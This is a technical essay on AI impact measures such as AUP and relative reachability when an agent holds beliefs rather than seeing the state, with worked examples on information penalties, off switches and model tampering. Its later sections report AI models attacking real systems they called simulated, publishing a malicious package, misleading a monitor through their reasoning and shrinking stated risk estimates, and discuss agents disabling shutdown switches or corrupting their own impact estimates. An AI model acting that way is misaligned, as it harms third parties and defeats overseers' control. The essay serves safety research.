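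Applying reachability penalties unchanged to the resulting MDP, with beliefs in place of states, can penalize an agent for harmless observations. In a room where nothing moves, an agent that has learned where the vase is can't return to not knowing. The belief it would have kept by waiting is now unreachable, so the unreachability measure assigns the maximum penalty of 1 to a harmless look. Relative reachability has a further difficulty, because it averages over all states and there are infinitely many beliefs. It is better to define goals and target states in terms of the world, and use the belief only as the agent's starting point.

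### Three penalties and two cupboards

Take a single auxiliary goal and leave out AUP's scaling term. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the goal's Q-value for an agent that always sees the state, and $Q(b,a)$ the Q-value for an agent that has only the belief $b$ and its future observations. Three penalties suggest themselves:

- *State-averaged:* $\sum_s b(s)\,|Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)|$. The designer computes the ordinary penalty in each state and averages over the belief.
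- *Belief-value:* $|Q(b,a)-Q(b,\varnothing)|$. The designer compares what the agent can attain after acting with what it can attain after waiting, given what it knows.
- *Worst-state:* the largest value of $|Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)|$ among states with $b(s)>0$.

All three keep two of AUP's properties, for the same reasons as when the state is visible. Doing nothing incurs no penalty, and an agent with no task reward can't do better than staying idle, whatever it believes.

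They differ in how they treat information. Suppose a vase is in one of two closed cupboards with equal probability. The auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 if the agent opens the cupboard with the vase. The agent may open only one cupboard, and $\gamma=0.9$. A label shows which cupboard holds the vase. Reading the label takes one step and changes nothing in the room.

An agent that could see through the doors would open the right cupboard at once and earn 1 wherever the vase was, so the average of the state values is 1. The real agent can guess, which is worth 0.5, or read the label first and open the right cupboard one step later, which is worth 0.9. If it is too dark to read the label, the agent can only guess. This average therefore overstates the value the agent can attain by 0.1 with the lights on and by 0.5 in the dark.

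Hauskrecht proves that such an average is never too low:

$$V(b)\ \le\ \sum_s b(s)\,V(s).$$

Averaging the optimal values of the individual states, weighted by $b$, can overstate the value the agent can achieve without seeing the state. Any policy it can follow without seeing the state gets, on average, the weighted sum of its values in the individual states, and in each state it gets at most what the best policy for that state would get. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) describes a POMDP as an MDP in which the agent has to act the same way whenever its observations have been the same. The two values are equal if one such policy is also optimal when the agent can see the state. For instance, a goal of walking to the door does not depend on where the vase is, so averaging does not overstate its value.

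Now suppose the agent reads the label. The state-averaged and worst-state penalties are zero, because an agent that already knew the state could open the right cupboard on the next step whether it read or waited, and both would be worth 0.9. The belief-value penalty is 0.09, because the agent can attain 0.9 after reading but only 0.81 after waiting, when it still has to read the label before opening the cupboard. If the lights are about to go out, an agent that waits can only guess, which is worth 0.45, so the penalty for reading rises to 0.45. AUP's usual scaling term divides the penalty by the value after waiting, which widens the difference between the two cases, since 0.09 divided by 0.81 is about 0.11, while 0.45 divided by 0.45 is 1.

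Two more actions show what each penalty responds to. The agent could throw out the left cupboard without checking it, or tear off the label without reading it.

| Penalty | Read the label | Throw out the left cupboard | Tear off the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-averaged | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Belief-value, lights stay on | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Belief-value, lights about to go out | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
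| Worst-state | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Overstated values can make a penalty too low as well as too high. The state-averaged penalty is lower than the lights-on belief-value penalty for reading the label, and higher for throwing out the cupboard. The lights-on belief-value penalty is the same for losing the cupboard as for losing the label, because either loss leaves the agent with an even chance of finding the vase.

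The right penalty depends on whose options the designer wants to protect. An owner who knows where the vase is loses 0.45 on average if the agent throws out the left cupboard, and nothing if it tears off the label. The state-averaged penalty matches these losses. A guest who knows only what the agent knows loses 0.36 from either action. When Turner introduced AUP, he treated the agent's ability to achieve goals as a stand-in for people's ability. That is a reasonable approximation when both see the whole room, but it becomes doubtful when people know things that the agent doesn't.

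Hauskrecht also describes a tighter approximation called QMDP, which assumes that the agent is ignorant now but will see the state after its next action. It averages the Q-values before any comparison, so a penalty built on it would be

$$\Big|\sum_s b(s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)\big)\Big|.$$

Reading the label again adds no penalty, since the agent expects to learn where the vase is anyway. For the same reason, an agent that chooses its actions by QMDP sometimes never gathers information. The QMDP penalty takes the absolute value after summing over states, so a gain in one state can cancel a loss in another. Suppose the agent uses its one try on the left cupboard without reading the label. If the vase is there, it gains 0.1 by not waiting, and if the vase is on the right, it loses 0.9. The state-averaged penalty is 0.5, and the QMDP penalty is 0.4.

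### Should an agent pay for information?

The charge for reading the label is no accident of the example. The value of a belief is a convex function, which Kaelbling and colleagues explain by noting that an agent in great doubt can't choose its actions well. Write $b_o$ for the belief after observation $o$. If looking changes nothing else, the beliefs $b_o$ average to the belief that the agent started with, and convexity gives

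$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\,V(b_o)\ \ge\ V(b).$$

On average, an observation never reduces what the agent can attain, and it often increases it. A measure that penalizes changes in either direction penalizes every such increase.

This is often the wrong incentive. Hauskrecht gives the example of a doctor who can wait, order tests or operate. Ordering tests is usually part of being careful, but the belief-value penalty would penalize it because a diagnosis makes more goals attainable. The cupboard example shows how much the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the agent's task is to throw out one cupboard, and either will do. With the lights on, the penalty is 0.09 for reading the label first and zero for then throwing out the empty cupboard, but 0.36 for throwing one out blind, so it favors reading first. If the lights are about to go out, the penalty is 0.45 for reading the label and zero for throwing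 out a cupboard blind, although the blind throw destroys the vase half the time.

There is some reason to penalize an agent for what it learns, though. An agent that reads an administrator's password also changes nothing in the room, but it can then do much that it couldn't do before. The state-averaged penalty doesn't count this gain at all, because it is calculated as if the agent could see the whole state and so already knew the password.

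A designer can remove the charge by penalizing only decreases. Naiff and Goel write relative reachability and AUP as members of one family,

$$d(s;s')=\sum_{i} w_i\, f\big(V_i(s')-V_i(s)\big),$$

where $s'$ is the baseline state, $w_i$ is the weight of goal $i$, and $f$ is the absolute value for AUP but counts only losses for relative reachability. The same choice is available with beliefs in place of $s$ and $s'$. If only decreases count, reading the label costs nothing, while tearing it off still costs 0.36 with the lights on.

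Penalizing only decreases in attainable value removes AUP's protection of the off switch, because disabling the switch increases attainable value. Learning a fact also increases it, so a single difference in value is not enough to distinguish learning from escaping shutdown.

The state-by-state values can distinguish reading the label from disabling the switch. Reading leaves every $Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)$ at zero, whereas disabling the switch makes it nonzero in any state where someone is about to press the switch. A designer could therefore add the state-averaged penalty, taken with the absolute value, to the belief-value penalty, applied only to decreases. Reading the label would then incur no penalty, tearing it off with the lights on would incur a penalty of 0.36, and disabling the switch would still be penalized. Reading the password would also incur no penalty, so an agent with access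 to secrets would need a separate restriction.

### The worst state still possible

Evidence seldom rules a state out, which is a difficulty for the worst-state penalty, although the penalty looks attractive for an agent that might be wrong about something important. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The robot starts with equal probability in squares 1, 2 and 4. After two moves east without seeing the goal, its probabilities are 0.10 for square 1, 0.16 for square 2 and 0.74 for square 4. However long it continues without seeing the goal, none of these probabilities reaches zero.

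If a fragile object stood next to square 1, the worst-state penalty would stay the same however unlikely that square became. In a warehouse where any closed box has a one-in-a-million chance of holding a vase, the robot would be penalized for a broken vase whenever it crushed a box. Worst-case reachability errs in the opposite direction, because its penalty disappears when the vase might break anyway. The worst-state penalty instead takes the largest difference, so it rises to its maximum and begins to resemble Shah's constant penalty.

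A designer could ignore states with a probability below some threshold, but the result would then depend on how finely the model divides the possibilities, as it does with worst-case reachability. The worst-state penalty makes most sense for a short list of named possibilities that the agent can rule out, such as someone being inside a machine before it starts.

For other cases, the state-averaged penalty is the better default if people can see what the agent can't, because it measures damage to the room regardless of what the agent knows. It also requires much less computation than exact belief values. The belief-value penalty is needed when the concern is the agent's own power, including the power it gets from information.

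### AUP without states

Turner's 2018 version of AUP avoids the choice of states altogether. The agent has a history $h$ of actions and observations, and a model $p(o\mid ha)$ that predicts the next observation $o$ after action $a$. An auxiliary goal is a function $u$ that gives a stretch of history a score between 0 and 1. One can work out what the agent can attain for that goal by looking ahead one step at a time. With $k$ further steps to come after action $a$, it is

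$$Q_{u,k}(ha)=\sum_{o}p(o\mid ha)\,\max_{a'}\,Q_{u,k-1}(haoa').$$

The sum averages over what the agent might observe, and the maximum lets it choose its next action $a'$ after seeing $o$. When no further steps remain, the score that $u$ gives to the stretch of history since the evaluation began takes the place of the maximum. Write $Q_u$ for the value with the full horizon of $m$ further steps. The penalty for an action is

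$$\text{Penalty}=\sum_{u}2^{-\ell(u)}\,\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\big]\Big|,$$

where $\ell(u)$ is the length of a program that computes $u$, so simpler goals get more weight. Both histories contain the plan up to the action in question. In $h_{\text{action}}$ the agent also takes that action, and in both it then does nothing until the plan would have ended. If the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down, the penalty for walking compares "open, walk, wait" with "open, wait, wait".

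Neither formula includes the state. A history always contains at least as much information as a belief, so this is a belief-value penalty whose goals are defined over observations. It too penalizes the agent for gaining information. Turner proved that any action that changes how well the agent can pursue its task also changes how well it can pursue some other goal, so looking is always penalized when it helps with the task.

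Two of Turner's examples show how the agent's beliefs enter the calculation. In the first, "anticipated shutdown", an agent stands in the leftmost of three squares, and a person can switch it off. After shutdown the agent receives no more observations, and every goal scores 0. There are three auxiliary goals with equal weight, one for being in each square. The agent believes that the person will try to switch it off with probability 0.95. If it disables the switch, each of the three goals rises from 0 to 1 in those cases, so

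$$\text{Penalty}(\text{disable})=\tfrac13\times0.95\times(1+1+1)=0.95.$$

Turner divides this by an impact unit of 0.5, the assumed effect of a small reference action, which gives a penalty of 1.9. The task is worth at most 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If it shuts itself off, it changes the outcome only in the other 5% of cases, and the penalty is 0.1.

In the second example, "bad priors", the person needs one turn to get the switch ready and another to press it. The agent at first puts the chance of shutdown at only 0.1%, so the scaled penalty for disabling the switch would be about 0.002. The agent is already on the square that its task rewards, and it stays there. Then it sees the person getting the switch ready and becomes nearly certain of shutdown. The penalty compares each action with waiting from the current history, not with the outcome the agent first predicted. Waiting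 now leads to shutdown, so the penalty for disabling the switch is again about 1.9, and the agent lets the person go ahead.

The mistaken belief does little harm here because it lowers the benefit of disabling the switch along with the penalty. An agent that expects shutdown with probability $q$ gains at most $q$ by preventing it and incurs a penalty of $2q$. The penalty may be too small, however, if the agent has another reason to disable the switch. If the switch blocked its path and a detour reduced its task reward by 0.01, an agent that put the probability of shutdown at 0.1% would disable the switch and accept the penalty of 0.002.

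Turner worked these cases out by hand. The experiments published with them used small gridworlds and goals defined on the whole board, so they did not test the version defined over histories. Naiff and Goel later proposed studying a similar setting, in which the agent has only an imperfect model that predicts observations from past observations and actions. They suggested restating existing impact measures for that setting and testing them in toy worlds.

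### Hidden goals are different from hidden states

POMDPs also appear in work on side effects where the agent observes the full state of its environment but doesn't know what people want. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models this situation as a delayed specification assistance game. A person knows the true reward function $R$, while the assistant knows only a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions. The person announces $R$ at a random time, and the assistant pursues it from then on. Before the announcement, the assistant's actions can't reveal anything about $R$ or affect when the announcement comes.

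Suppose the announcement comes with probability $p$ at each step. They prove that the best behavior beforehand is the best policy in an ordinary MDP with the reward

$$R'(s)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(1-p)\,R(s)+p\,V_R(s)\big]$$

and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$, where $V_R(s)$ is the best attainable value for $R$ from state $s$. The assistant balances the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue whatever goal it hears later. The problem becomes this simple because the assistant's belief about the goal stays fixed at $\mathcal{D}$ until the announcement, so the planner only needs to keep track of the visible state.

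The average of $V_R(s)$ over goals is correct here because the assistant will know the goal before it has to act on it. The average of state values has the same form, but it overstated what an agent could attain without knowing the state. Suppose the agent can see a vase in the left cupboard and a jug in the right one, and on the next step the owner will ask for one of them, with equal probability. If the agent waits, it can fetch either, so it attains 0.9. If it throws out the left cupboard, it attains 0.45. In the earlier case, where the vase's location was hidden, nobody was going to tell the agent where it was, so the agent had to use a step to read the label or guess.

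The same policies are optimal if one writes the reward as a penalty compared with inaction:

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V_R(s_i^{\varnothing})\big]-V_R(s_i)\Big],$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward function and $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state at step $i$ if the assistant has been idle since the start. This gives the penalty weight a meaning that AUP's $\lambda$ lacks: it is the odds that the announcement comes at a given step. With $p=0.1$ the weight is about 0.11, and with $p=0.5$ it is 1. The paper gives the limit the wrong way round when it says that the weight goes to infinity as $p$ goes to 0. By the formula it goes to zero, which fits the paper's own remark that an assistant that never expects to learn the goal can do no better than maximize $\bar R$.

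The likeness to AUP is limited. There is no absolute value, so the assistant earns reward for gaining options, and Turner and colleagues warn that the assistant might prevent people from correcting it. Deleting the baseline term would also leave the best policy unchanged, because the idle course is the same whatever the assistant does. An assistant whose average reward is the same everywhere would keep as many options open as possible. The plain bonus in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* creates the same incentive, which can lead an agent to take a dish away from someone about to eat it. The 2022 paper treats that earlier work as roughly a special case of its own result. Solving the hidden-goal problem exactly therefore does not prevent interference unless $\mathcal{D}$ already reflects that people want to eat.

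The experiments used two gridworlds in which the agent sees everything. One has a box that can get stuck in a corner, and the other has a person pacing back and forth. Turner and colleagues let a plain agent and an AUP agent act for ten steps, then assumed that each learned the true goal and pursued it perfectly. They repeated the comparison for 1,000 random goals. With the box, the AUP agent scored higher on 78% of the goals, with an average advantage of 15.59. With the person, it scored higher on 49%, with an average advantage of 1.22 and a median slightly below zero. They could not explain the difference between the two gridworlds. When the true goal was the task without the side effect, the AUP agent's advantage was 472 with the box and 495 with the person. For the exact opposite of that goal, it scored only 2 lower with the box and 20 lower with the person.

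These results support AUP as a way to stay useful when the goal is uncertain, at least in the world with the box. They provide no evidence about hidden states. They also don't help decide whether to penalize all changes or only some, because an AUP agent without the absolute value behaved identically in both worlds.

An agent in a real building usually faces both kinds of ignorance. A designer can then average over goals while computing each value from a single belief about the room:

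$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\big|Q_R(b,a)-Q_R(b,\varnothing)\big|.$$

This formula assumes that the agent will be told the goal in time but has to find out the state for itself. If the agent can also ask people what they want, it has to find out the goal too. Each $Q_R$ assumes that the agent already knows $R$, so the formula assigns no value to asking, just as the state-averaged penalty assigns no value to reading the label.

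## How a belief-based penalty can miss real effects

A belief-based penalty measures what the agent expects to change, and those expectations can be vague, incomplete or wrong. The agent can sometimes lower its penalty by knowing less.

### Acting before looking

Suppose a robot's task goes better if it pulls a lever that works only at noon. Pulling the lever makes a storeroom either easier or harder to reach, with equal probability. A label on the way there shows which. The only auxiliary goal is to fetch something from the storeroom, and its attainable value is 0.5 if the robot doesn't pull the lever. Pulling it either raises that value to 0.8 or lowers it to 0.2.

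If the robot hasn't read the label, the average value after pulling the lever is 0.5, the same as after waiting, so the belief-value penalty is zero. If it has read the label, it expects 0.8 or 0.2, and the penalty is 0.3 in both cases, even though reading the label doesn't change what the lever does to the storeroom.

This happens because the absolute value is a convex function. Write $D(s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)$ for the change in attainable value in state $s$. The beliefs $b_o$ that the robot might hold after looking average to its original belief $b$, so

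$$\Big|\sum_s b(s)D(s)\Big| \;=\; \Big|\sum_o \Pr(o)\sum_s b_o(s)D(s)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_o \Pr(o)\,\Big|\sum_s b_o(s)D(s)\Big|.$$

The left side is the penalty for acting without looking first, and the right side is the average penalty for the same action after looking. The inequality always holds for the QMDP penalty. It also holds for the belief-value penalty when knowing the state doesn't help the agent pursue the auxiliary goal after it has acted or waited, as in the lever example.

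With $\lambda = 1$ and a task reward of 0.2 for pulling the lever, a robot that pulls it blind gains 0.2. If the robot read the label first, it would lose 0.1 by pulling, so it would leave the lever alone and gain nothing. A robot that plans ahead therefore avoids reading the label. Reading it also incurs a penalty of 0.15, because a robot that wanted to reach the storeroom could use the label to pull the lever only when that helped. The robot would still avoid the label if the penalty counted only decreases, because after reading it the robot would pull the lever only when the label showed that this was safe, and would gain 0.1 on average instead of 0.2.

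The wobbling vase involved a similar cancellation, but nobody could have known that outcome in advance, whereas here the fact is already settled and the robot chooses whether to find out. A designer can test for the fault by giving the agent the observation and recomputing the penalty for the same action. If the average penalty rises, the agent may have a reason to stay ignorant.

The state-averaged penalty removes that reason because it takes the absolute value within each state, so it is 0.3 whether or not the robot reads the label. The agent's total reward for a step is then $r(s,a)-\lambda|D(s)|$. This is an ordinary function of state and action, so free information can never lower the agent's expected reward.

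### What the agent cannot perceive or model

The state-averaged penalty covers only states that the agent's model includes. Krakovna points out that limited perception is partly useful. If an agent can't perceive air molecules, rooms that differ only in where the molecules are look the same to it, as they do to people. But the agent may also fail to perceive a poisonous gas, so she doubts that designers should limit an agent's perception to human level.

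Failing to perceive something is less serious than failing to model it. The robot that walked past the curtain couldn't see the vase, but its penalty still included the risk that it had broken the vase. Likewise, a robot without a gas sensor can predict a leak if its model includes gas and pipes, but if the model leaves out gas, the predicted change is zero.

The version of AUP defined over histories can fail to penalize the gas leak even when the model includes the gas. Its auxiliary goals score only observations, so an action incurs no penalty if it leaves the agent's future observations unchanged. Krakovna worried that random auxiliary goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner replied that the version he proposed for the real world does not reward states, so these arrangements alone would not affect the penalty. That answers the worry, but it also means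 that a gas leak incurs no penalty unless its consequences eventually reach the agent's sensors.

Symbolic planners, which describe the world as a list of facts that are either true or false, have the same weakness. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, describes a truck that leaves oil on every square it crosses. Animals can't enter oily squares, so the truck's direct route to a factory blocks all three goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have. If the truck cleans a few squares on the way, it blocks only one. The planner can find the better route because its model records which squares are oily. Without those facts, both routes would appear harmless.

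That paper defines a side effect as a change to the state in the planner's model. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define it as a change in the real world, because an inaccurate model may fail to predict such a change. They distinguish a model that cannot express an effect from one that can express it but wrongly treats it as impossible. In the second case, even an explicit instruction to avoid the effect may fail, because the planner can choose a plan that satisfies the instruction in its model but causes the effect in the real world.

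Learned models will probably bring both risks and benefits. People who did not build a model may not know what it contains, so they may leave important things out of their instructions. But a general-purpose model may be able to express side effects that its users never thought of. One recommendation is for models to learn more of an action's effects than one task requires. Another option is to show a person several plans and let them choose, since they may know about effects that the model can't represent, but this takes human effort that isn't always available.

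People can also report damage afterwards. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that learns a penalty from such reports even when it can't observe the damage itself. It then avoids as much of the damage as it can without giving up more than a set amount of task reward. They consider this method unsuitable for safety-critical effects because the task still has priority, and they warn that feedback can be costly, biased or late. For example, a report about poisonous gas may come after someone has breathed it. Reports of milder damage that arrive while the logged penalties are close to zero are good evidence that the model is missing something.

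### Doubting that the surroundings are real

An agent can accurately model what an action does and still be wrong about where it is acting. Suppose it assigns probability $q$ to its surroundings being real, and an action does damage $D$ if they are real and none if they are simulated. The state-averaged penalty is then $qD$, so at $q=0.01$ the agent counts 1% of the damage.

That is the correct average if one such situation in a hundred is real. If the belief is false, the penalty is a hundred times too small. The task reward may not shrink as well, because an agent that thinks it is in a simulated exercise still expects credit for completing it. With $\lambda=1$, a reward of 1 and damage of 20, an agent that knows its surroundings are real expects to lose 19 by acting, but at $q=0.01$ it expects to gain 0.8. In Turner's "bad priors" example, a low estimate of the chance of shutdown reduced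 both the penalty for disabling the switch and the benefit of doing so. Here, a low $q$ reduces only the penalty.

In 2026, AI models attacked real computer systems that they described as simulated. The incidents show how unreliable the beliefs behind a belief-based penalty could be, though not how such a penalty would have performed, since none was in use. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter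 a security company's database.

In that first account, from July, Anthropic blamed the attacks mainly on the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In a fuller assessment in September, it added a fourth incident and withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

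The investigators replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and asked the model how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. A penalty based on the second answer would have counted at most 2% of the damage.

The evidence did not justify such a low figure. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model judged only about 1% that way. The model also became less willing to admit real-world effects as the run went on. It acknowledged possible effects in about 88% of its answers shortly after deciding to publish the package, but in about 15% by its 250th action. A penalty recomputed from those answers at each step would have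 fallen as the attack progressed.

Better evidence changed the model's stated beliefs more than its actions. Signs of a real system just before it committed to the plan raised the share of replays in which it stated that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it searched for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Correcting an agent's stated probability may therefore not be enough, because that probability may not determine its actions.

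Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In 89% of answers it said that its target was a real company, but in 75% it also said that it had permission to attack. A penalty on changes to the world would have counted the attack's damage in full, because such a penalty doesn't depend on permission.

When Turner introduced AUP, he thought an agent with a very inaccurate model was unlikely to have a large impact unless someone placed it near the means to do so. The Mythos 5 incident weakens that reassurance, because Mythos 5 understood computer systems well enough to break into one, and its reasoning went wrong on only one fact about its situation.

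One remedy is to compute the penalty from a separate model's belief, but that model should probably not read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor on the Mythos 5 run. When the monitor could read only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions. It flagged only about 1% when it could read the model's reasoning, which persuaded it that the setting was simulated.

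A designer can also set $q=1$ by rule, so that the penalty is always calculated as if the surroundings were real. This applies the worst-state penalty to a single named possibility. The rule would also penalize the agent for attacking a practice target, so the designer would need to list the exempt systems. Software outside the agent should enforce that list. When the investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

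### When the world model changes

A measured impact can also change because the agent has learned something. Suppose a robot's model distinguishes only a whole vase from a broken one. With $\gamma_r=1$, breaking the vase makes one of the two states unreachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of ½, while walking across the room has no penalty. The robot then learns that the floor has ten patches of dust, none of which it can restore after stepping on it. The first footprint now makes half of all states unreachable, so its penalty is also ½. With the stepwise baseline, once the robot has crossed all ten patches, the penalty for breaking the vase is $1/2^{11}$, or about 0.0005, which is too small to protect the vase even though the robot's model is now more accurate.

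Naiff and Goel describe this danger more generally. Every agent has to compute impact with its own imperfect model, and a measure that once matched people's idea of impact may stop matching it when the model changes. They compare this to a person who loses their faith and no longer regards private blasphemy as serious. A designer can detect such shifts by keeping a list of reference actions, such as breaking a vase and crossing a room, and scoring them again after each model update.

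Turner's 2018 version of AUP already does this with its single reference action, whose effect it remeasures at every step. This can correct a change in the penalty's overall scale but not a change in ranking, such as when leaving a footprint comes to be penalized as much as breaking a vase. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate impact classifier on human ratings after the agent has learned its world model, without changing that model. They warn that the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

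An agent may also lower its measured impact on purpose. If its model stopped distinguishing whole vases from broken ones, it could break them without a penalty. They argue that the incentive to tamper is even stronger with impact measures than with rewards, because an agent that corrupts its own impact estimate becomes freer to pursue its goals in the real world. In 2023 they found little research on either tampering or model refinement for impact measures.

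A designer can remove this incentive by making the planner use its current model to score the whole plan, including the steps after any tampering. The current model still predicts a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by planning to corrupt the model. The same rule removes the incentive to cover a camera if the auxiliary goals refer to the vase itself.

A penalty can also miss real effects when its auxiliary goals refer only to observations. Turner described an agent that builds a device to detect which goal it is pursuing and show it the observations that this goal rewards. The device can keep every auxiliary goal as attainable as before, while the agent changes the world as much as its task requires. Turner proposed adding a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the task can be worth, to any action that doesn't make the task more attainable than doing nothing would. This rule would usually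 penalize building the device. It would also penalize closing the front door on the way to the shops, which protects the vase but doesn't help with the shopping. Turner acknowledged that the rule might be too strict and that other tricks probably exist.

### What other people know

Most impact measures also leave out changes in people's beliefs. If a robot moves a vase to another cupboard, the owner may spend an hour looking for it. Relative reachability and AUP still give a small penalty, because the move is easy to reverse and the robot knows where the vase is.

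Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, call such changes epistemic side effects, meaning changes to the knowledge or beliefs of people or machines that the agent's objective did not specify. An agent can create a false belief, for instance by secretly eating a cake that someone expects to find in the fridge. It can move people's things and leave them not knowing where those things are. It can also cause harm by giving true information, as when an assistant tells someone that a shop is open during a pandemic and the person goes there and gets infected.

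Their remedy adapts the reward in *Be Considerate*, which depends on how well others can do afterwards, to a person who sees only part of the state. Let $h$ be the person's history of observations and $V(h,s)$ the total reward they can expect if the true state is $s$. The history determines what the person will do, and the state determines what will happen when they do it. At its last step the robot receives

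$$\alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h,s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are weights and $P$ is the robot's probability distribution over the person's possible value functions.

An experiment tested this in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and a person comes in afterwards. The person can't see the robot's actions or look inside closed cupboards. One comparison robot considers only its own task, and another considers the person but assumes they can see everything. The table shows how much reward the person loses because of the robot's actions.

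| Situation | Considers only its task | Assumes the person sees everything | Considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | Person never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| A "wet floor" sign stands in the robot's path | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

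The robot that assumes the person can see everything puts all the utensils in the most convenient cupboard, though the person may look where they used to be. It also knocks over the sign, since a person who could see the wet floor wouldn't need one. The third robot puts things back where the person expects them, at a loss of 4 to itself, and goes around the sign, at a loss of 2.

The tests are small and favorable to the method. The robot sees everything, all actions are deterministic, and the experimenters wrote the person's possible policies by hand. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier workshop paper by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, suggests that the robot could estimate the value functions by simulating the person under many possible goals. To do this, the robot would need to know what the person can observe and have equivalent actions available.

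The bonus also rewards the robot for improving the person's situation, so Klassen and colleagues suggest capping it at the value the person could expect at the start. The cap removes the reward for improvements beyond that value, but it uses the starting state as a baseline, so it can still give the robot a reason to interfere.

The method also doesn't directly penalize deception. A false belief counts only if it lowers the person's expected reward, so a robot could mislead someone without penalty if the lie never affected what they achieved. Klassen and colleagues propose modelling beliefs explicitly, though they note that people forget things, fail to draw conclusions and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. Keeping beliefs stable would be a poor substitute, because people need to change their beliefs when the world changes. Klassen and colleagues' definition of epistemic side effects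 also covers machine observers, such as the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. Misleading a monitor in this way is an epistemic side effect that can also hide the agent's physical side effects.

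## Computing and estimating the penalty

The published algorithms for computing relative reachability and AUP penalties take shortcuts that are harmless in deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, these shortcuts can produce wrong penalties. When parts of the state are hidden, some of the exact quantities are impossible to compute.

### Replacing the deterministic shortcuts

Krakovna and colleagues built their table of reachabilities from the agent's experience. At first, each state counts as reachable only from itself. When the agent moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the program updates $R(x;y)$ for every state $x$ that leads to $s_t$ and every state $y$ that it can reach from $s_{t+1}$. A shortest-path update of this kind has the form

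$$R(x;y)\ \leftarrow\ \max\{R(x;y),\ R(x;s_t)\,\gamma_r\,R(s_{t+1};y)\}.$$

This update treats the observed move as one that the agent can reliably repeat. Suppose a robot can always fetch a cup from an open cupboard in one step. If it slams the door, its next attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, and otherwise the handle breaks off permanently. With $\gamma_r=0.9$, slamming the door lowers the reachability of having the cup from 0.9 to 0.09, a loss of 0.81. But once the robot has observed one successful attempt after slamming the door, the update sets the reachability after slamming to 0.9 as well, so the measured loss is zero.

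The expected update follows from the definition of reachability. For $x\ne y$,

$$R(x;y)=\gamma_r\max_a\sum_z P(z\mid x,a)\,R(z;y),\qquad R(y;y)=1.$$

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can apply this repeatedly until the values settle. Otherwise the agent can keep an estimate $Q_y(x,a)$ for each action and move it a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, towards each new sample:

$$Q_y(x,a)\ \leftarrow\ Q_y(x,a)+\alpha\big[\gamma_r\max_{a'}Q_y(z,a')-Q_y(x,a)\big],$$

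where $z$ is the state that followed, and the maximum is replaced by 1 if $z=y$. Lucky and unlucky attempts now average out. One observed move can update the estimates for every target, but a world with 1,000 states and five actions needs five million entries. The agent also has to try the risky action many times, or learn about it in a simulator.

Inaction rollouts contain another shortcut. The rollout value $RV_x(s)$ is the discounted average of $V_x$ along the idle future, and the paper computes it from the single state that follows $s$ when the agent does nothing. When several states can follow, splitting off the first term of the average gives

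$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\,V_x(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\varnothing)\,RV_x(s').$$

The recursion printed in the paper also multiplies the last term by $1-\gamma$, which does not match the paper's definition. With $\gamma=0.99$, the definition gives an effect two steps ahead 98% of the weight of an immediate effect, while the printed recursion would give it less than a ten-thousandth.

The corrected recursion is enough for relative reachability and attainable utility if the designer wants to compare averages, because each side of the comparison then has its own number. It is not enough for unreachability, which depends on how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state at each step of two idle futures. That measure needs a recursion over pairs of states:

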